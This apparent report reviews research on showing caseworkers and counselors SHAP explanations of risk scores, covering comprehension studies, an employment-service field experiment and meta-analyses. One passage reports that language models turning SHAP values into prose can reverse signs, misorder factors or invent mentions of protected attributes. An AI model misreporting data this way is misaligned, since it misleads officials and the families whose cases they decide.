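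Public descriptions of other tools are too vague to show what staff see. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* describes Idaho's plans for a tool that gives workers risk scores along with "risk indicators" and case histories. Safe and Stable Futures reports that the state has since deployed its model. Neither explains whether the indicators are the factors that raised the score or facts that worry caseworkers. In the Netherlands, the benefits agency UWV uses a weekly score for the risk that someone will need social assistance once their unemployment benefit ends. The public register entry for UWV's *Customisation scan* lists eight kinds of information behind the score but doesn't state whether employees see which ones affected a given person's score.

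### Turning SHAP values into sentences

Some developers now want to replace the table with a paragraph. They give a language model the prediction, the factor values and the SHAP values, and ask it to write an explanation in plain English. Zytek, who led the work on Sibyl, has since helped build one such system, Explingo.

Readers may well prefer prose. *NEURON* (2026) compares SHAP output with written explanations of clinical predictions, using criteria meant to reflect human judgment. The written explanations scored 0.81 overall, against 0.56 for SHAP. The gap was wider for how well they helped readers make sense of a prediction, at 0.79 against 0.27. The factors mentioned in the written explanations covered 94 percent of the total SHAP weight. But SHAP output without any design work is a weak baseline, and a table like Sibyl's might have done better.

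A written explanation can also misreport the SHAP values. It may put factors in the wrong order, misstate a value or reverse a sign, which makes a factor that lowered the score seem to have raised it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to catch these errors. One program writes an explanation from the four factors with the largest SHAP values. Another extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each factor and compares them with the original table. A third turns any mismatches into instructions for a rewrite. This process checks the text against the SHAP values but does not check whether the prediction is right for the family.

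*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may flip the signs of SHAP values they treat as "counterintuitive", and may do so more for some social groups than for others. In Larimer County, a participant noticed that missing birth dates appeared as protective and questioned it. A language model might have written that the missing dates raised the risk, which sounds more sensible. The oddity would then have been missing from the screen but still present in the risk model.

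The same paper considers explanations that mention a protected attribute, such as gender, that developers left out of the risk model. Any such mention must come from the language model, since an unused factor has no SHAP value. Two explanations can also report the same factors correctly but differ in tone, with one sounding encouraging and the other discouraging. For a score about a parent, tone could matter as much as the order of the rows.

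A fixed template would avoid most of these risks. Software could fill in "Earlier referrals: 4. This raised the predicted risk" directly from the table, so it could not reverse the sign or invent a reason. The text would be duller than a paragraph from a language model, but a caseworker could check it more quickly.

Even well-written explanations may not help people use a prediction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) took a method whose written explanations had already been rated highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity. They applied it to 60 forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and tested whether the explanations improved performance on five tasks. The first task was to estimate each forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. Answers were right 41.7 percent of the time with the SHAP values and the model's general accuracy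 figures, and 39.2 percent of the time when the written explanation was added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but confidence was higher overall when they were shown. A control experiment indicated that this rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. In another task, some forecasts were based on altered data unlike anything in the model's training data. The explanations seemed to make these unreliable forecasts harder to spot because they gave sensible-sounding reasons for strange inputs.

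No caseworker took part in these tests. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and stood in for the readers. Both are now well behind the best models, and people may react differently. Still, the forecasting model had only nine factors, and most people understand its subject from their own heating bills. A child-protection model with hundreds of factors would be a harder test, and a family whose records are mostly in another county is the sort of unusual case where a fluent explanation could do the most harm.

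## Whether readers understand factor contributions

Larimer County's screeners called the SHAP table helpful in about nine out of ten analyses, but nobody tested whether they had read it correctly. Researchers have since tested other readers of such charts. Most can pick out the largest factor, but far fewer know what the numbers mean, and many draw conclusions the chart does not support.

### Measuring comprehension

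Researchers test objective comprehension by asking people to predict a model's output for a new case, answer questions about a chart, or say what would happen to the prediction if a factor changed. The easiest method is to ask people to rate their own understanding, but this measures only how well they feel they understand.

The family in the earlier worked case shows how felt and objective comprehension can differ. The model predicts a 34 percent chance of removal, against a baseline of 10 percent. A SHAP chart would show 11.7 points for the earlier referral, 9.7 for the infant and 2.7 for public benefits. A tester might ask these questions about it:

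| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which factor has the largest share? | The earlier referral |
| Do benefits raise or lower the prediction, compared with the baseline? | They raise it |
| What would the model predict if this family had no earlier referral? | You cannot tell from the chart |
| Is an earlier referral the most important factor in the model as a whole? | You cannot tell from the chart |
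| How well do you understand this chart, from 0 to 10? | None; this records a feeling |

For the third question, the figure for a family with no referral must be 18 percent or lower, because the predictions in the full table average 18 percent when the referral entry is merely unknown. Many readers would instead subtract 11.7 from 34 and answer 22 percent. If they got the first two questions right, they might still give themselves a 9 out of 10.

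The same explanation can help with one kind of question and not another. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes a study in which people used a set of rules to predict a system's output quickly and accurately. They were slower and less accurate when they used the same rules to answer what-if questions.

A test can also reward participants for trusting whichever explanation looks most sensible. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw three image-recognition models that made the same decisions on five images, and had to pick the most accurate one using only their explanations. SHAP was one of the methods tested. The researchers had chosen images for which the more accurate models gave more reasonable explanations, so participants could succeed by picking the most sensible-looking one. Caseworkers can't rely on this strategy, because a bad score can also have a sensible-looking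 explanation.

### Questions about SHAP charts

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of SHAP charts, two online experiments with a total of 546 participants. Participants had to have a bachelor's degree. The charts explained a model's predictions of Boston house prices, using 12 factors such as the crime rate and the number of rooms.

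Each participant saw two of three common chart designs. The bar chart gives each factor its own bar, starting from a shared zero line. The waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, from the baseline to the prediction. The force plot puts all the factors in one strip, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. Participants answered nine questions about each chart.

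Based on the first experiment, a typical reader of the bar chart would correctly answer about 87 percent of basic questions, such as which factor contributed most. The same reader would correctly answer about 44 percent of questions about whether factors raised or lowered the price, and about 49 percent of questions about adding contributions together. Each of these last two groups included one very hard question that lowered its percentage.

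One of the hard questions was what would happen to the predicted price if a particular factor increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value compares the house with a baseline, not with a slightly changed version of the same house. Yet 91 percent of participants expected the predicted price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many of them used common sense, reasoning for example that more crime must make a house cheaper, which may be true of houses but does not show how the model would respond. Earlier research found similar misunderstandings among data scientists, so the mistake is not confined to beginners.

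Some of the other questions are weaker tests of whether readers understand SHAP. In one, readers had to say which factors would increase the predicted price "if they were not considered by the model", and the right answers were presumably those with negative shares. But ignoring a factor doesn't necessarily change the prediction by that factor's share. In the earlier example of a family with an open case, the open case had a share of zero, but ignoring it would have raised the average prediction from 30 to 32.5 percent. A reader who understood SHAP perfectly could therefore lose marks, so the scores for direction and adding are only a rough guide to understanding.

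The more elaborate charts did not help. The waterfall plot is meant to show that the contributions add up, but overall its readers did no better than those with plain bars. Readers of the force plot did worse in the first experiment, especially when they saw it before any other chart. In the second experiment, the researchers reversed the reading order of the waterfall plot and moved the positive contributions in the force plot to the right, but saw no notable improvement. They tentatively recommend bar charts, which Larimer County's table already used.

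### Cancer risk, explained two ways

SHAP's averaging over combinations of factors is hard to explain to a layperson, so a simpler method might be easier to understand. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares SHAP with one such method, Occlusion-1, which sets one factor to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and measures how much the prediction moves.

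Both methods explained QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex as the patient. Participants read vignettes, which were short fictional descriptions of patients visiting a family doctor. One patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite, whose predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer was 31.9 percent.

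The researchers showed SHAP values only as charts, but they showed the Occlusion-1 results either as charts or as a list of sentences. For the 65-year-old patient, the first sentence in the list attributed 30.8 percentage points of risk to difficulty swallowing. This means that if the patient had no difficulty swallowing and nothing else changed, the model would predict a risk of about 1.1 percent.

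But the simpler method can lead readers to a different mistake. The six contributions listed for this patient add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times the risk they are supposed to explain. The factors strongly reinforce each other, so removing almost any one eliminates much of the same risk. SHAP avoids this by making the contributions add up to the risk being explained.

The first experiment used data from 94 members of the general public recruited online, and the second used data from 69 medical students in the UK. Half of each group compared SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half compared SHAP charts with the sentences. Everyone saw one low-risk and one high-risk patient with each kind of explanation.

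Participants could generally name the most important factor. Among the public, 72 percent got at least three out of four right, as did 86 percent of the students. They then chose the best of four descriptions of what a factor's percentage meant, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. For SHAP, the reported odds correspond to about 32 percent correct among the public and 24 percent among the students, both close to chance. For Occlusion-1, the figures were about 24 and 39 percent. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant in either group.

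The test may have underestimated how well readers understood the SHAP explanations. The answer marked correct described the percentage as a "representative importance" of the factor's value compared with its baseline, calculated across various settings of the other factors. One answer marked wrong was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". That is a reasonable summary, because a healthy 40-year-old has almost no risk of this cancer, so a patient's SHAP values add up to nearly the whole predicted risk. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too difficult.

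Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The next table shows how much higher the Occlusion-1 explanations scored than the SHAP charts. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Rating | Group | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Public | +0.04 | +0.80* |
| Felt understanding | Medical students | +0.51 | +0.67* |
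| Trust in the explanation | Public | +0.39 | +0.46* |
| Trust in the explanation | Medical students | +0.57* | +0.23 |

The researchers conclude that format often mattered more than content. The public's ratings of their own understanding support this, since the simpler method, Occlusion-1, had almost no advantage over SHAP as a chart but a clear one as text. These ratings were about one point higher for the Occlusion-1 text than for the chart. Among the students, however, the two formats scored about the same for understanding, and only the chart earned significantly more trust than SHAP did.

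The study did not present SHAP values as text to anyone, so it cannot show whether sentences would have removed the difference. The researchers thought no short text could represent SHAP fairly. An agency could still use a sentence such as "This raised the predicted risk", which is true but leaves out the averaging. People who preferred the sentences felt they understood more, but did not show that they understood the numbers better.

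### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who has learned how a model works should be able to predict its output without seeing an explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) with 236 online workers, nearly all of whom had degrees. The model was a random forest that predicted Dutch house prices from ten factors. One group saw SHAP values and another saw no explanation. The other two groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would lead to a different prediction. One of these groups saw a single set of changed values, and the other saw a range for each factor.

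Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's prediction and any explanation. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the factors and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. After each answer, they saw the correct figures and the explanation, so they had plenty of chances to learn.

No group predicted the model's output significantly better than the others. In the first round, people who saw SHAP values did not estimate the true prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation, though the ranges did help. Röber and colleagues count this improvement as better understanding of the model, but a person can estimate a price well just by staying close to the model's prediction. The second round is a better test, and the ranges had no clear advantage in it.

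The experiment had about 60 people per group, so it could have missed a small benefit from SHAP. The task was also demanding. A caseworker would have to do something similar, with far more factors, to notice that a score was unusual for that kind of family.

### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works much better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A clear chart may encourage this illusion by making a complicated model look simple.

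In 2021, Chromik and others looked for this illusion in people reading explanations that divide one prediction among its factors, as SHAP does. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants overestimated how much they had learned. They also treated explanations of single cases as information about the model in general. In the worked case, a reader making this mistake might conclude from one family's chart that earlier referrals are the most important factor for every family.

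Xuan and colleagues then tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 online workers in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. Nearly four in five participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

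One explanation was a bar chart of how important each factor was to the model as a whole. It did not use SHAP, but it looked much like the rankings analysts make by averaging absolute SHAP values. Participants were right 68 percent of the time about the one statement that could be judged from the chart. The other statement was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The chart did not show whether a factor raised or lowered risk, so the right answer was that it was impossible to tell. The reported results imply that only about one in five participants recognised this.

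Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were more confident in their answer than those who recognised that the chart did not give enough information to decide. Participants found this chart and a plot of how two factors affected the prediction the easiest types of explanation to understand, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these two most often. Those who did well on questions about what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what was missing.

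If a SHAP ranking uses absolute values, an agency director who sees "age of parent" at the top cannot tell from the ranking whether the model gives higher scores to younger or older parents. The director may assume an answer from experience without realising it.

Readers' ratings of a chart give some indication of how well they understand it. In the house-price experiments by Collaris and colleagues, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. But participants who knew more about artificial intelligence found the charts more informative and scored slightly lower overall. It may therefore be a mistake for a manager to rely on the most technically confident person in the office to interpret a chart.

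Other recent evidence for adding text to SHAP charts consists of ratings. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that laypeople felt they understood SHAP charts better with a written explanation, and better still when the text was tailored to the context. Subject experts gained little from the tailoring and wanted a short explanation. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one participant called the explanation "very helpful but hard to trust" because the mechanisms behind the system were unknown. Agencies that collect only helpfulness ratings would not learn whether people find an explanation hard to trust.

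### Recurring misreadings

Some mistakes are much better documented than others. The percentages below come from different tests, so they do not show which mistake is most common overall.

| Misreading | Measured frequency | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| A factor's share shows what would happen to the prediction if the factor increased | 91 percent | Online participants, mostly with degrees (Collaris and colleagues) |
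| A ranking for the whole model shows whether a factor raises or lowers the risk | About 80 percent | Online workers in the UK (Xuan and colleagues) |
| The percentage beside a factor means something other than its SHAP value | About 68 percent of the public and 76 percent of medical students, on a difficult test | Online participants and medical students (Rago and colleagues) |
| One case's explanation describes the model in general | Observed, but no figure reported | Participants in the 2021 experiment |
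| A factor that lowers the score keeps the child safe | Individual comments only | Child-welfare screeners in Larimer County |

Readers may also take a factor's share as evidence that the factor causes the outcome in the real world. The house-price experiments suggest that they do, but the 91 percent figure does not measure this, because the researchers did not ask participants why they expected the price to change.

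None of the tests with scored answers involved caseworkers or other public officials. They used online participants and medical students instead. The evidence from child-welfare screeners consists of ratings and comments. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) described SHAP plots as confusing, and two thought the plots might be misleading.

Caseworkers might do better than the people in these experiments because they would use the same model every week and could receive training. In the house-price experiments, scores generally improved with the second chart, after only a few minutes of practice. Caseworkers also know what the factors mean in their own field. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that explanations of single decisions assume the reader understands the factors, but an online worker may not know what a "screened-out referral"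 is.

But knowing the field could make some mistakes more likely. If people guessed the effect of crime on house prices from common sense, a screener with 15 years of experience may be even quicker to guess the effect of a parent's drug treatment on a risk score. The medical students knew more about illness than the public and were better at finding the largest factor, but they were no better at recognising what a SHAP value was. It seems safest to assume only that caseworkers can find the largest bar, and to test whether they understand the rest of the explanation.

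Readers may not need to understand factor contributions fully. A screener can use the chart to check which facts the score already includes without knowing how SHAP averages over combinations of factors. But believing that the chart shows what would make a child safer could do a lot of harm, because the screener might choose services on that basis.

A warning might prevent some of these errors. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly or adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) develops the second idea into a method for pairing explanations so that one corrects likely misreadings of the other. For example, a SHAP chart could appear beside the score the model gives the same family when one entry is changed. This would correct mistakes about how much that change affects the score, but Larimer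 County's screeners easily mistook that kind of display for advice on what to do.

An agency could easily test whether its own staff understand factor contributions. After training, it could show them a chart for a past case and ask what would happen to the score if one factor increased, with "You cannot tell" among the answers. If nine out of ten get it wrong, as the house-price participants did, the training needs more work before staff start using the charts.

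## Whether caseworkers decide better when shown SHAP values

Caseworkers who read a SHAP chart correctly might still decide worse with it, while even a misread chart might help by prompting a second look at an odd score. To test whether the chart improves decisions, researchers have to show it to some caseworkers and not to others, then follow what happens to the people scored. One team's results from such a test in a public employment service suggest that SHAP made counselors' assessments of high-risk jobseekers less accurate, but the study's design makes this finding quite uncertain.

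### The employment-service experiment

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in an unnamed European Union country, though the labels on the counselors' screens are in Portuguese. Counselors there must assess every newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment, defined as being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The researchers gave them an XGBoost model that used 95 factors and produced a probability and a label of low, medium or high risk.

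The researchers randomly assigned six job centers to two versions of the screen, three to each. At three centers, 79 counselors saw the probability, the label and six factors chosen by SHAP value. At the other three, 77 counselors saw only the probability and the label. Both groups could keep the label or replace it with their own, then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on which jobseekers had stayed unemployed.

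For a high label, the screen listed the six factors that had raised the risk most. For a low label, it listed the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium label, three of each. A counselor looking at a high label therefore saw no factors that had lowered the risk, even if some had large negative SHAP values. The experiment tested a more one-sided display than Larimer County's table, which shows both kinds of factor.

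### A factor that contradicted counselors' beliefs

Counselors have their own ideas about who will struggle to find work. Wan and colleagues argue that a short, clear list of factors makes any conflict with those ideas stand out, so the counselor gives the surprising factor too much weight and neglects the rest of the case. For example, if the screen lists a 58-year-old engineer's college degree as a reason for high risk, a counselor who thinks degrees help people find work may spend the appointment disputing that point and pay too little attention to the engineer's age or months out of work.

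The researchers inferred the counselors' beliefs from the records of the centers without SHAP, rather than asking them. They used one lasso regression to find the factors associated with a high label from the model, and another to find those associated with counselors raising or lowering the label. The model tended to predict a higher risk for college-educated jobseekers than for otherwise similar people, but counselors tended to lower their labels.

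### Accuracy and confidence

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model labeled high-risk. A final assessment counted as correct if the counselor kept the high label and the person stayed unemployed for a year, or if the counselor lowered the label and the person did not stay unemployed that long. The regression adjusted for the model's predicted probability and for the quarter of the year.

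When college education was not among the six factors SHAP listed, counselors with SHAP were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counselors without it. When college education was listed, the gap was 10.4 points larger, at 13.9 points. The comparison cases for the second result came from centers that didn't show SHAP, and were those where it would have listed college education.

A second regression separates the labels counselors kept from those they changed, and a third does the same for confidence. The summed coefficients give these differences between counselors with and without SHAP.

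| Counselor's decision | College education among the six factors | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Difference in confidence (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high label | No | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept the high label | Yes | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Lowered the label | No | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Lowered the label | Yes | −19.2 | −0.06 |

The second row seems to show false confidence, because counselors felt surer of the labels they kept but were right less often. The increase in confidence is small, equivalent to about one rating in six moving up by a point. The fall in accuracy is uncertain, since neither of the two coefficients behind it is statistically significant on its own. The evidence for the 19-point drop is stronger, but in that case counselors were slightly less confident than their colleagues without SHAP.

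The coefficients also suggest that counselors knew something useful about college-educated jobseekers. When counselors without SHAP lowered a label, they were right about 27 points more often if college education would have been on the list than if it would not. With SHAP, the difference was about 5 points. Perhaps counselors without the display lowered the label only for graduates who had other things in their favor, while counselors who saw a degree listed as a risk reacted to the degree itself. That would fit the researchers' idea about attention, but they did not measure what counselors looked at or thought about.

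### Reasons for caution

Although the regression includes thousands of cases, the researchers randomized only six job centers. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six show SHAP values, so even if SHAP had no effect, the actual choice would have a one in 20 chance of producing the largest drop in accuracy. The published standard errors appear to treat the cases as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

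This problem is worst for the 3.5-point difference, which could mean that jobs were easier to find near the three centers with SHAP, so more of the high labels turned out wrong. The further 10.4 points are harder to explain this way because they come from comparing two kinds of case within the same centers. A local difference could explain them only if it affected college-educated jobseekers more than others, which is possible if, for example, one center served a university town.

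The two groups of counselors were similar in age, education, length of service and gender. But they differed significantly in how many jobseekers they saw each month, according to an appendix to Wan and colleagues' 2022 paper on the same trial. Counselors with less time per person might rely on the display differently.

The method for finding counselors' beliefs is also open to question. A counselor can only lower a high label, so any factor that often leads to a high label will tend to coincide with downward changes, whatever counselors think of it. The 2022 paper lists a social integration subsidy, a form of income support, among the factors that led counselors to lower the label. Since this subsidy raised the model's predictions far more than college education did, it could have counted as a second conflict. The later paper tests only college education, so it cannot show whether accuracy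 fell because of the conflict or because of something else about graduates.

The pandemic also affected the outcomes. Everyone who registered during the trial spent at least half of the following year in the pandemic. Final assessments of people with high labels were about 8 points more accurate in 2020 than in late 2019, probably because more of those people stayed unemployed. A counselor might have had good reasons to lower a graduate's label in January 2020, before a lockdown closed off the jobs the counselor had in mind. Wan and colleagues accept that their result applies to the period of the trial, and that counselors' disagreement with a model could improve decisions at other times.

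Counselors chose which labels to keep or change after seeing the display. If SHAP affected that choice, the 7-point and 19-point differences compare different sorts of jobseeker. Part of the overall drop could also come from counselors changing more labels, since changed labels were less accurate than kept ones in both groups.

Acting on an assessment can also make it look wrong. If a high-risk label gets someone a training place and the training helps them find a job, the label counts as an error. Counselors who trusted a high-risk label more because of SHAP might have offered more help and so appeared less accurate. The researchers did not report what support people received.

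The experiment found no sign that six SHAP factors helped counselors judge high-risk cases, and some evidence that they did harm. The explanation based on conflicting beliefs is plausible but much less certain.

### Other findings from the same trial

An earlier conference paper, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), reports a milder result. It found that SHAP explanations slightly raised counselors' confidence in their final decisions and had "a negligible effect on the decisions' quality". The two results may be compatible. The six centers registered about 45,000 people during the trial, and the later analysis covers only the 5,728 cases with a high label. A drop in accuracy among those cases could be hard to see in an average over all assessments.

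In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues examined when confidence rose. They identified the seven factors that best accounted for counselors' final assessments, such as age and previous long-term unemployment, and counted how many appeared among the six SHAP factors. Counselors with SHAP rated their confidence 0.25 points lower than counselors without it when none of the seven appeared, and about 0.03 points higher when at least four did.

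The paper describes this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. But most of the difference comes from counselors losing confidence when the display did not match their beliefs, which could be useful if the mismatch made them reconsider. The seven factors are also an imperfect measure of what counselors believed, because the counselors made their assessments after seeing the model's label. The significance test reshuffled individual cases rather than job centers, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

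Uneven confidence in the predictions could still affect who gets help. Suppose two jobseekers have the same predicted risk, but the list of SHAP values for one matches the counselor's beliefs. If there is only one training place, that jobseeker may get it because the counselor feels surer about the prediction.

The two papers are hard to reconcile. According to the first, counselors became relatively more confident when the display matched their beliefs. According to the second, when the display contradicted a belief about college education, counselors became more confident in the high labels they kept. Perhaps the display had persuaded the counselors who kept those labels. In either case, higher confidence did not indicate better decisions.

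Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied how counselors in a public employment service saw and used a risk tool, and whether they felt attached to or detached from decisions. They concluded that the expected benefits of such tools, including equal treatment, are complicated to achieve in a public agency. The experiment fits that conclusion because the same display seems to have affected counselors differently from case to case.

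### Agreement with professional judgment

Larimer County's screeners most often said they trusted a score because it matched their intuition. A Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), tested this more directly by varying agreement and explanation separately. It presented 124 police officers with up to three fictional crimes each: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to go to intercept the fleeing suspects.

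The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which location would match most officers' professional judgment. They randomly varied whether the system recommended that location and whether it gave a reason. For the robbery, the reason given for one location was that suspects often escape by the highway. Officers then chose a location and answered questions about their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average trust in each group, based on 294 responses.

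| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matches professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.38 points more when it agreed with professional judgment, a clear effect in the statistical analysis. Giving a reason raised trust by about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

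Selten and colleagues conclude that explanations matter much less than whether the officer agrees with the recommendation. But their margin of error includes an explanation effect of up to 0.4 points, as large as the estimated effect of agreement, so the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the table, explanations seem to have raised trust only when the officer would have disagreed with the recommendation, although this difference between the rows was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, explanations have the most influence when they could either correct an officer's mistake or lead the officer to abandon a sound judgment.

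The fictional crimes had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone decided better. The reasons were single sentences written with the help of police officers, and officers probably found them easier to understand than a SHAP chart. Even these reasons did little to persuade officers who disagreed, so an agency should not expect a list of factors to persuade experienced staff to follow a score they think is wrong.

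### Choosing whether to look at an explanation

In both experiments, the explanation appeared whether or not people wanted it, but many real systems show it only when the user clicks a button. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied who chooses to look. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. Only some earned a bonus that depended on repayment.

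In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when offered one. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the predictions and to avoid the explanations. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

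People who stood to gain from the AI's advice apparently preferred not to learn that it might be discriminating. They do not seem to have been avoiding extra reading, because the gap faded when Chan hid the borrowers' race and gender or described the explanations as purely financial. Participants who did see that the AI penalized non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation, so the explanations could change decisions when people looked at them.

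A benefit agency might judge its staff by how much overpaid money they recover, and a screening team might have a target for how many reports it closes. Although caseworkers do not usually earn a bonus when a score turns out to be right, this pressure could give them similar reasons to use the score without opening the explanation. An agency could check this by recording how often staff open the explanations and comparing teams with different targets.

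Perhaps the best argument for showing SHAP values to caseworkers is that caseworkers can combine them with facts the model lacks. Chan's second experiment concerns this argument. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labeled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

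This new fact made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew to discount the label if the gap was the reason for it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose (by 23.7 percent) only when they were guided through the reasoning.

A screener may know that a family's four referrals all came from a feuding neighbor. A SHAP chart would show whether those referrals raised the score much, but the screener may feel that knowing about the neighbor is enough. Training could use cases like this to teach staff when the chart is worth opening, which would probably be more useful than a general explanation of how SHAP works.

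### Averages across many experiments

Results vary so much between single experiments that a meta-analysis, which combines many of them, is a better guide to what usually happens. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles about tasks in which people choose among fixed answers. People who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help. For an agency that already has a risk score, the relevant comparison is between predictions with and without explanations. In that comparison, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly.

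Even that gain may be overstated, because studies with a greater risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles found a positive effect overall but did not assess the risk of bias. Haag also compared feature attribution methods such as SHAP with counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to performance.

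Other meta-analyses have compared a person and an AI working together with each working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In other words, people often made good predictions worse or accepted bad ones they would have avoided by themselves. Showing people explanations did not reliably prevent this.

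A newer analysis by the same team found a similar pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

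Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without one. This is the most favorable recent average for explanations, but it provides little evidence about SHAP because the analysis excluded simple predictive models, and a generative model's written argument is very different from a list of factor contributions. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in ways that raised performance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

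These averages are evidence against the common assumption that a person who sees both a prediction and its reasons will naturally take the best from each. They do not mean that an agency should base decisions on the score alone, because the experiments compared people and AI on the same task by the same measure, whereas a child-protection model and a screener do different tasks.

### Where explanations helped

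Explanations have greatly helped some professionals. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which experts performed real tasks from their own fields. Some saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. Both groups saw the AI's predictions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmaps.

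Explanations can therefore help people who already have expert knowledge. Being able to check an explanation may matter more than how much the expert knows. When a heatmap highlights part of an image, an inspector can look there and judge whether anything is wrong. A counselor who sees "age 58" on a list can confirm the person's age but not whether they will find a job. Some factors can be partly checked, such as a count of referrals when the screener can open the reports behind it.

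Explanations have also helped people judge text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments. In one, participants had to spot deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation reliably made them more accurate. The paper also estimates that if people had used the explanations to get all the useful information out of the text, their accuracy could have been roughly 10 percent higher in one experiment and 15 percent higher in the other than with the AI's prediction alone. Here too, participants had the evidence in front of them, and the explanation could direct them to it.

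By contrast, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The study suggests that AI tools that explain their reasoning can lead to worse decisions than tools that only make a recommendation. Like the participants in the heatmap experiments, the evaluators knew their field, but they could not see directly whether a proposal would succeed. In that respect, their task is closer to a caseworker's.

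### Learning from outcomes

People may also need to find out when the AI was wrong before explanations can help them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants received the correct answer after each case. In only 10 of the 74 studies did participants receive it in at least one experimental condition. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand.

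When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of them did better alone. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the two together did about 0.30 better, but that estimate comes from only 24 results and the true value could be zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, and that explanations give them something to learn from.

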